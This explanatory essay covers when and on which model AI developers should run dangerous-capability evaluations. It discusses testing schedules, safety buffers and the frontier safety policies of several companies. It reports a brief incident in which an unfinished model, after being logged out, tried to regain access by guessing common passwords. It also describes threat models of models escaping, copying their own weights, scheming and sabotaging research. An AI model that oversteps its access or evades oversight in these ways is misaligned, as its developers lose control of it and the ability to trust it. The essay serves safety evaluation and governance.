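# When to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and which model to test when none is best at everything

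## What is tested, and when a model can first do harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would make severe harm easier, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out AI research with little human involvement. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests because training a model on a huge body of text and code gives it abilities they did not individually choose, and much of what it can do comes to light only afterwards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave this as one reason frontier models need their own rules. They added that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that a model's abilities can spread quickly.

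*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its developer's systems and keep copies of itself running elsewhere). Companies usually test for fewer. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, they typically test for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and autonomous AI research, and some also test for deception.

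Whether a model can do harm is a separate question from whether it tends to, which Shevlane and colleagues leave to what they call alignment evaluations. For capabilities, their working rule is that a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

A developer has to decide when to run these tests and which model to run them on. Timing is hard because a model can do some kinds of harm long before the public can use it. Choosing the model is also hard, since a company usually has several at once, each in several versions, and perhaps none is best at everything.

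### A harmless task and its score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document the company publishes alongside a release, includes a task in which the model must speed up a program that trains a language model. Anthropic sets the threshold at a speedup of more than four times, which it equates with four to eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 5 achieved an average speedup of 68.54 times, and 14.19 times on a harder version that starts from code that is already efficient.

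Speeding up a training program is harmless in itself, but Anthropic used this task and others like it to rule out a larger danger. The danger is that an AI system could do or greatly speed up the work of whole teams of top researchers, in weapons development or in AI itself, quickly enough to upset the balance of power between states. A model that cannot do a day's engineering cannot replace an engineer, so a low score is enough to rule this out. Research also takes judgement about what is worth doing, so a high score does not show that a model could replace researchers.

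Opus 5 scored above the level set for top human performance on all but two tasks in the suite. Anthropic now reports these scores only for comparison with earlier models. It still concluded that Opus 5 is below its threshold for automated AI research, because the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff who had been using it every day, and because AI assistance had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

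The same results are mixed, which is why the choice of model takes thought. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored lower than Opus 5 on the hard version of the speed task (8.36 times) but higher on a compiler-building task, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, compared with 80.91% for Opus 5.

### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Developers set thresholds in advance, describe them in words, and then pick test scores to stand for them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches "CB-2", which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced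 team could use it in place of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

For CB-1, Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test on Opus 5:

- On two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable, the model scored 0.802 and 0.872.
- On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.59. Human experts averaged 0.221.
- On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening at companies that make DNA to order, it succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all 10.

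These scores are inconclusive, and Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the threshold. It treats Opus 5 as though it had, and so applies protections including software that screens conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model.

On CB-2, Anthropic's judgement went the other way. Opus 5 passed at least one mark on each of the two relevant tests, but Anthropic decided it falls short of the threshold, largely because it got stuck checking its own work in longer and more open-ended projects. The decision therefore involves a good deal of discretion beyond the score, which can make the outcome stricter or more lenient. Some discretion is unavoidable because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, a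 model may give sophisticated laboratory guidance and still be no substitute for the biological materials and physical experiments.

A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to draw out the most the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it involves prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and repeated attempts. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of how companies test, Stein-Perlman (2024) also asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Because testers will still miss something, he wants a safety buffer between the score that raises an alarm and the level the developer considers dangerous. The buffer must also cover improvement between tests, so a developer that tests less often needs a wider one.

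Tests also take time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack can take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. The most realistic tests have people work through a simulated attack with and without the model, and they are so expensive that the Forum doubts whether developers can run them on every model. A developer therefore has to start testing well before it needs the results.

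### The stages of a model's life

In the first, long stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast amount of text. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an ordinary benchmark may reveal little about a model at this early stage, before any fine-tuning.

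Next comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or for finishing a task. This stage turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and the developer also trains it to refuse some requests. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. It bases its verdict on the version it plans to release and on the trend across the earlier snapshots.

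The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. This stage usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. During internal deployment, a model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and some staff may use versions that lack the usual safeguards. A company can also keep a model internal permanently, in which case a duty to test before release never applies.

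Developers can release a model in stages. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually as evidence of safety builds up, and the Forum describes early access for trusted partners and low limits on use. What the model can do may also change after release, because the developer may fine-tune it again or connect it to new tools, and users find ways of prompting it that no tester thought of. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessment whenever significant new information about a released model's abilities appears.

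### The last useful moment to test

A test can prevent harm only if the developer gets the result in time to act on it. Stein-Perlman concludes that different threats require different test times. The table follows this rule and adds misuse by staff as a threat.

| Harm | Latest useful test | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | During training | Tighten security, or pause training |
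| The model itself acts harmfully, for instance by escaping | Before internal deployment | Withhold access and tools, add monitoring |
| Staff misuse the model | Before internal deployment | Restrict and log its use |
| Outsiders misuse the model | Before release | Add safeguards, or limit or cancel the release |
| Later changes make the model more dangerous | At intervals after release | Update safeguards, or withdraw the model |

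The case for the early dates comes from *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR argues that a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, simply because a company possesses it or uses it privately. Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell their products, which makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. The same approach would make sense for AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. METR prefers to compare powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before deployment.

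Theft sets the earliest deadline for testing. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use. METR notes that stopping a training run does not end the danger of theft in the same way, because the weights already exist. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that an estimate of the risk from theft therefore has to include fine-tuning.

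Tests can show a developer how much protection the weights need, but they can't prevent theft. Strong security probably takes longer to build than a test takes to run, so even testing during training may be too late. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities and to avoid building models that their precautions cannot handle. Shevlane and colleagues had similarly proposed testing smaller models before a large training run and delaying the run if the results are bad enough. The risk of theft also continues after training. Delaney and colleagues think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

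Stein-Perlman says the threat to test for before internal deployment is harmful action by the model itself. He is most concerned about escape, but also about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims in order to gain power. METR's examples are a model that sabotages AI research, copies its own weights off the company's computers, or persuades people to help it. If staff have already worked with the model for months, a test just before release comes too late for all of these threats and for misuse by employees.

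METR adds that a model could misbehave during training or fine-tuning, in which case even testing just before internal deployment would be too late. In a minor example from the Opus 5 system card, a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of the model, which tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic saw no significant risk in such actions, which served the user's task. But it has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which its August 2026 Risk Report attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

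Another difficulty with testing before internal deployment is that some evidence comes only from internal use. Anthropic's most important evidence about Opus 5's research ability, for example, came from staff who used the model in their daily work. METR's minimum demand is for tests before *widespread* internal use, which is looser than Stein-Perlman's rule and allows some of this evidence to be gathered first. A developer could run its automated tests, then let a small team use the model under close watch, and only then open it to everyone else. The Forum describes a similar precaution for models that show a large jump in ability, in which only essential teams have access until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

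Testing close to release, as is traditional, still works well for misuse by outsiders. People with few resources generally need broad access to a model before they can do much damage with it, so the Forum considers this timing reasonable. A release that the developer can quickly modify gives some further protection against harms that build up gradually, but little against a sudden disaster.

METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though insufficient alone, and concedes that it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. The disagreement is therefore about where most of the risk lies and where extra effort should go. There is little dispute about when models can first do harm. The Forum, whose members include the companies METR was addressing, accepts that deceptive or autonomous models, and models that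 would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries, could do harm before deployment, though it adds that testing during training still poses technical problems. Outside evaluators have been slower to change their practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) reports that they had mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, even though the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

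## 2023 to 2025: testing at fixed steps of computation or time

A developer that knows the last useful moment for a test still has to decide how often to test before and after it. The first company policies required developers to test again after each fixed step, measured in computation or in months, whether or not anything seemed to have changed.

### The first rules: 4x, 2x and 6x

Anthropic (2023) put the earliest of these policies, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, into effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early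 signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own requirements for security and deployment, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities reached a level whose requirements the company had not yet met.

To get warning before a model reached the next level, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, a run that uses it with twice the computation of the last run counts as a fourfold increase. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic estimated it from results such as the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the old method would have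 needed four times the last run's computation to reach the new model's loss, the increase is fourfold.

The three-month clause was there to catch gains from fine-tuning, tools and better prompting, which a rule that counted only computation would miss.

Anthropic recognised that it could overshoot a threshold by accident, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests are slow, so it aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. If a model only just avoids the alarm, the next test starts when effective compute has grown 4x. Effective compute can then grow by another half (6 / 4 = 1.5) during the test before the buffer is used up. This leaves no margin for a test that underestimates the model. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in its definition of level 3, which included any ability that further post-training could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training.

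If a test result triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and revise the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would also make non-binding forecasts of the model's abilities before each training run.

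OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework reportedly called for evaluations to run "continually", with a new round whenever effective compute had doubled. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and said only that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

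If a company last tested a model at one unit of effective compute and trains its successor to 20 units, 2x steps require tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, 4x steps require tests at 4 and 16, and 6x steps require a test only at 6. With 6x steps, the finished model would therefore have more than three times the effective compute of the last version tested, unless a separate rule requires a test before release. Anthropic explained why its buffer had to be larger than its step, but not why the step should be 4x.

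Google DeepMind said it would design "early warning" tests to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Its researchers tentatively suggested setting the alarm for self-proliferation at the point where a model is likely within 6x of the critical level. If the tests are 6x apart, that alarm could come too late, because a model could fall just short of it at one test and be past the critical level by the next. The developer needs to be nearly certain that a model at the alarm is still more than 6x away.

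How often a company would complete one of these steps depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal under which companies would need a regulator's approval to train and deploy the largest models, puts the growth of training computation at over four times a year since 2017, with algorithms improving about as quickly. Together these give roughly 16x growth a year, so the frontier would complete a 2x step every three months, a 4x step every six and a 6x step about every eight. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) uses lower figures, with training computation doubling each year and better algorithms halving the need for it every nine months. That comes to about 5x growth a year and a 4x step every ten months. On either estimate, the three-month clause would normally trigger a test first between large runs.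 The rule on computation would matter mainly within a run, when effective compute climbs much faster.

### Cheap tests often, full tests rarely

A fixed multiple sets the same interval between tests throughout a training run, but some steps are more dangerous than others. Early in a run, a model is usually still less capable than its predecessors, whose abilities the developer already knows. Later it may become more capable than any model tested so far.

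Hillebrandt therefore proposed, a month before the first company policy, that tests should become more frequent as a run uses more computation. The intervals would shrink exponentially once training had passed 10^22 operations, so that developers checked the model several times before it caught up with the previous frontier. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset would also first train a model with far less computation, pause, and check how much better it was. If this small model was already ahead of the last big one, the developer should expect a jump and could stop there. Anthropic similarly suggested that models at higher safety levels might need a test at every doubling of computation, or a more conservative buffer.

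Repeating a proper dangerous-capability evaluation at every doubling would be very demanding, because each one may require fine-tuning and, by the Frontier Model Forum's figures, days or weeks of work. Loss is easy to measure, and according to Hillebrandt some developers already tracked it during training, but few tested for real abilities.

One solution is to run a quick test often and the full test only if the quick one gives cause for concern. Anthropic allowed for this from the start. For example, it might give a model a simple multiple-choice test for a particular risk, and run a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well.

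This is safe only if the quick test triggers a warning before the full test would. An easier version of the full test should do so, because a model that can do the hard version can presumably do the easy one. A different kind of test is riskier. The more weakly its scores correlate with those of the full test, the lower the developer has to set the warning threshold, and the more often the developer will run the full test unnecessarily.

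Loss is an especially uncertain guide to a model's abilities. Hillebrandt notes that it tends to improve early in training while useful abilities lag behind, so a run may look ordinary until an ability appears. Some of these jumps come from crude scoring. If a test gives marks only for an exactly correct answer, a model scores zero until it gets every step right, so gradual progress looks like a sudden jump. Hillebrandt wanted developers to find out whether loss can predict results on the harder tests, and to stop training automatically if results jumped. The post is short and reports no experiments, so it is best read as a list of things to try.

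*Certified Safe* recommends that, before training, a company give the regulator an estimate of how the model's abilities will progress. Estimates at checkpoints would then help to show how predictable and manageable that progress is. Any rule with fixed steps depends on progress being predictable, since a buffer of 6x gives little protection if a dangerous ability can appear within a single doubling.

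### How large the safety buffer must be

The buffer has to cover progress during the test itself, as well as progress between tests and whatever weak elicitation missed.

Task length is a convenient measure for working this out. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. If a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can handle tasks of length *L*, and sets its alarm at a shorter length *A*, the buffer is the ratio *L*/*A*.

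The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alarm. The developer starts its next test after an interval of *I* months, and the test takes a further *T* months. If task length doubles every *D* months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^((*I* + *T*)/*D*) by the time the result arrives. If weak elicitation made the first test understate the model by a factor of *E*, its true starting point was not *A* but *E* times *A*. The developer therefore finds out in time only if:

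*L*/*A* > *E* × 2^((*I* + *T*)/*D*)

The table applies this formula to a test that takes two weeks. The last two columns assume, for illustration, that tests understate task length by a factor of 1.5 and that the danger begins at tasks of 40 hours.

| Task length doubles every | Interval between tests | Growth before the next result | Buffer needed, with the allowance for elicitation | Where to set the alarm |
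|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.8x | 2.8x | 14.5 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3.1x | 4.6x | 8.6 hours |
| 7 months | 3 months | 1.4x | 2.1x | 18.9 hours |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.9x | 2.9x | 14.0 hours |

The doubling times come from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for the period since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and from Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are close to four months. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was shorter still, at 89 days, which would mean growth of 2.3x with a three-month interval and 4.7x with a six-month one. The companies had none of these estimates when they wrote their first rules.

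Growth in task length is only a stand-in for growth in danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model may get much better at long programming jobs without getting any better at helping someone grow a pathogen. Conversely, if a model can already do all but one of the steps in an attack, a small improvement that supplies the missing step may matter more than several doublings of task length. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing testing schedules than for deciding when to trigger a test.

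It also assumes that the developer can pause training as soon as it gets a bad result. If the developer keeps training while it builds better security, the exponent must also include the months this takes.

The allowance for elicitation is the hardest part to estimate. Google's Project Naptime used basic elicitation techniques on a set of cybersecurity tests whose original testers had made no effort at elicitation, and raised the score on one class of test from 5% to 100%. When the error can be that large, it hardly matters whether the interval between tests is three months or six. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), states that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

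The same formula shows that tiered testing with a rough quick test helps most when progress is fast. Suppose the developer runs a quick test every month and runs the two-week full test only if the quick one raises the alarm. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 1.3x before the full result, compared with 3.1x if the developer runs the full test every six months. If the quick test could raise the alarm too late by a factor of two in task length, the 1.3x rises to 2.6x, which is still better than 3.1x. With the same error and a doubling time of seven months, tiered testing would allow growth of 2.3x, and the developer would do better with full tests every six months, which allow only 1.9x.

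### Anthropic's first year under its own rule

On the web page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps an account from October 2024 of how well it had followed the first version. The company had reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the provisional tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
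- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk to the safety of its models. It said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. It thought its tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models, and it began to track missing techniques systematically. Anthropic also admitted that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. For the buffer, it had relied on rough predictions and its observations so far, which it considered acceptable as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

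The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It extended the testing interval from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush their elicitation and produce worse tests.

This has some merit, because a rushed test understates the model's capabilities, and weak elicitation can cancel the benefit of a shorter interval. The 4x rule also stayed in the policy, so a much larger model would still trigger a test before six months had passed. The growth figures in the table include progress from larger training runs, so they overstate how much progress could build up under the calendar clause alone.

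Even so, the three extra months multiply the required buffer by about 1.7 if task length doubles every four months, and by about 1.35 if it doubles every seven. The change is worthwhile only if the extra time improves elicitation by at least as much. Anthropic gave no estimate of either effect. It also believed that its existing test results were unlikely to be far too low. If so, better elicitation would raise them less. In the same update that lengthened the interval, Anthropic conceded that it could not reliably measure the buffer.

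The missed deadline was also a weak reason for doubling the interval. At a four-month doubling time, three days add less than 2% to task length. Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and allowed a full month for each round of tests. The growth to cover would then have been 2.0x, compared with 3.1x for a six-month interval and two weeks of testing. This would have meant more work, with staff spending a quarter of the year or more on testing.

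Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. The episode also shows the advantage of a rule with numbers in it, because it is much easier to tell whether a test was three days late than whether a company has tested "as appropriate".

### How later policies treat frequency

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety policies, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so. METR compared the twelve policies and found that nine cover when and how often to run evaluations. The exceptions were those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI.

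In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the same twelve companies more strictly. They work at SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, and they scored each company on 65 criteria. One of these is evaluation frequency, which they treat as a commitment to test at regular intervals. They gave Anthropic full marks because, in their reading, only its policy fixed the frequency in terms of both time and computation. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

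| Company | What triggers a test | Score for frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 4x increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | 100% |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold | 90% |
| Microsoft | Quick tests during and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | 75% |
| G42 | Evaluations throughout the model's life, with internal reports at least every six months | 50% |
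| Magic | A score above 50% on a coding benchmark, or plans to release a model beyond the coding frontier | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | The first external release, then later versions that are materially more capable | 10% |
| OpenAI | Each frontier model meant for release, major new agents, and significant changes in deployment | 0% |
| Amazon | Training, release, and major updates | 0% |
| Meta | A first checkpoint, with further tests if the results call for them | 0% |
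| Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | No timetable that METR counts | 0% |

OpenAI, Amazon and Meta scored zero despite being on METR's list, because their policies name occasions for testing but no interval. By 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the three companies that wrote the first rules, had dropped the 2x and 6x steps from their policies, and neither committed to a regular interval. Naver, a South Korean internet company, still uses the 6x figure and treats the amount of computation as an indicator of performance.

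These grades depend on how clearly a company commits and have little to do with whether the commitment is adequate. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a policy describes a process, not how well a company has designed it or carried it out. Anthropic's six-month interval can therefore score higher than Naver's three-month one, although Naver's would need a smaller buffer. The ten-point gap is still hard to explain, because both policies combine a period of time with a measure of growth. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The grades are better evidence of which companies have committed to a timetable at all.

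The score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. By then the 4x and six-month steps no longer automatically triggered a full evaluation. In the wording that METR quotes, they defined when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, and a model below both thresholds needed no further testing. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around reports on the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

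A company might reasonably prefer to test when certain events occur rather than at fixed intervals. OpenAI's list of such events includes letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights, which can make the model more dangerous immediately, without further training. A company that tests every three months could miss this for weeks. Testing when there is a decision to make also focuses effort on tests whose results can affect what the company does.

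The weakness of testing when a model improves is that the developer has to know about the improvement before running the test that would measure it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an incremental update requires an evaluation if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. METR quotes Google DeepMind's answer to this problem, which is to run automated benchmarks when, for example, a training run ends. These benchmarks act as the quick tests in a tiered system, so the policy's reliability depends on how often they run and how well they track dangerous capabilities.

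Tiered testing had become common by then. Microsoft repeats a quick assessment every six months and follows it with a deeper one for any model that shows frontier capabilities. G42 begins with public and in-house benchmarks, and studies a hazardous capability in depth only if the benchmarks cannot rule it out. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, went further and postponed most of the design of its dangerous-capability tests until its models reached a set score on a coding benchmark. It promised to halt development if they reached that score before the tests were ready. This approach takes little work for a company behind the frontier, but it relies on coding skill as a warning sign for abilities as different as cyber-offence and help with biological weapons.

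The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, combines the two approaches. In the passages that METR reproduces, signatories agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, training computation, stage of development, or the access and tools that a model has. Depending on the results, they must widen or deepen the assessment, and they must complete a full one at least before putting the model on the market. The Code does not fix the size of any step, so a signatory could choose 2x or 6x in training computation, or three months or six, but would have to justify the choice as appropriate.

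## 2024: which model to test when neither is best at everything

Rules based on effective compute suit a developer with a single line of models, each more capable than the last. The developer tests the newest model, and the result covers the older ones too. Choosing which model to test is harder for a company like Anthropic, which had Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models in use at the same time in mid-2026.

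In his 2024 review of company practice, Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer should test every model that might be the most powerful in a given domain, because sometimes no single model is best on every test. After models reach a dangerous level, the choice depends on who will have access, so the developer should test the strongest model it plans to release for each kind of deployment. His examples are releasing the weights, offering customers deep access with little monitoring, offering shallow access with strong monitoring, and using the model only inside the company.

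The rule changes at the threshold because the argument for safety changes. Below the threshold, the developer argues that none of its models has the dangerous capability. If the strongest model in the domain doesn't have it, the weaker ones don't either, so one good test is enough. Above the threshold, the developer argues that its safeguards are adequate for a model that could do harm. Safeguards differ between a public service and an internal tool, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

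### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has one model in use and has just finished another. It tests both in three domains, on scales where a score of 60 triggers an alarm.

| | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 58 | 40 | 35 | 44.3 |
| New model | 45 | 57 | 44 | 48.7 |
| Highest score in the domain | 58 | 57 | 44 | |

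If the developer tests only the new model, it will conclude that biology capability is 15 points below the alarm. The real gap is 2 points, because customers can still use the deployed model. Suppose better prompting then adds 5 points to every score. The deployed model reaches 63 in biology, which should trigger stronger safeguards, but the developer sees only the new model's score of 50. A developer that tested only the deployed model would likewise underestimate the risk in cyber, where the new model scores higher.

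Each model leads in at least one domain, so their overall ranking depends on how much weight each domain gets. With equal weights, the new model ranks higher. If biology gets more than half the weight and the other two domains split the rest equally, the deployed model ranks higher. The developer can't determine the right weights from the models themselves.

An average also lets weakness in one domain cancel strength in another. Being poor at hacking doesn't make a model less useful to someone who wants help with a pathogen.

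Averaging also treats a point in biology as equal to a point in AI research, which nobody has shown to be true. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Using the highest score in each domain avoids this problem, because it requires only that a higher score on a test means more of the ability in question. But it doesn't show which domain's alarm threshold will be reached first, since the last 2 points in biology may take longer than the last 3 in cyber.

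The bottom row of the table does not describe any real model. It is useful for assessing misuse, because a person with access to both models can pick the better one for each task. It may overstate the threat from a model acting on its own if the harmful act requires several abilities at once. For that threat, the developer should look at each model's full set of scores.

### Why "newest" and "most capable" are poor guides

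A company's newest model can be far from its strongest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier. The trade publication R&D World compared Anthropic's figures for a test in which models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

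At the end of June, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, which did not advance the frontier either. It completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, while Mythos 5, released earlier that month, completed 47.0%. A developer that tested only its latest release would have badly underestimated what its models could do.

Choosing the model with the best overall reputation is safer, but that model may not be the best at a particular dangerous task. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. The UK AI Security Institute tested it and other Claude models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The Opus 5 system card reports that, in these tests, only the older Mythos Preview completed a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 got through fewer steps of that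 range on average than either Mythos Preview or Opus 5.

### How far abilities rise together

If all abilities improved together, mixed results would be rare and small, and a developer could safely test whichever model was most capable overall. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

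*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method is similar to item response theory, a set of statistical methods for relating people's ability to the difficulty of test questions. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

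Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, reports that a single number, a model's index value, predicts its scores on individual benchmarks surprisingly well. The essay also applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes to it positively, which means that a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at the others.

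A second, much weaker pattern is borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks that use software tools, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models. The five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. The remaining patterns are no larger than random data would produce.

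About half the variation therefore lies outside the general factor, though much of it may be noise. The general factor may also look stronger than it is, because most models lack scores on most tests. Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make abilities seem more closely linked.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as two tests of coding) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

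These figures give a rough idea of how often mixed results should occur. If scores on two tests follow a joint normal distribution with rank correlation *ρ*, the tests will put a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability:

1/2 − (1/π) × arcsin(2 sin(π*ρ*/6))

At 0.68, any two domains disagree about 25% of the time. Three domains form three pairs. In a mixed result, one domain disagrees with the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The share of mixed results is therefore 3 × 25% / 2, or about 38%.

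For two current models the true figure is probably higher. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to agree more, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. A developer choosing between models released a few months apart has a harder comparison. But if the new model is a direct successor with much more training, mixed results should be less common than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that dangerous capabilities are related to each other in the same way as ordinary ones. Few of the benchmarks in the index test dangerous capabilities directly, and the clearest examples, ExploitBench and Cybench, are about hacking.

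Whether mixed results become rarer depends on why abilities rise together. In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers invest in improving them all. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

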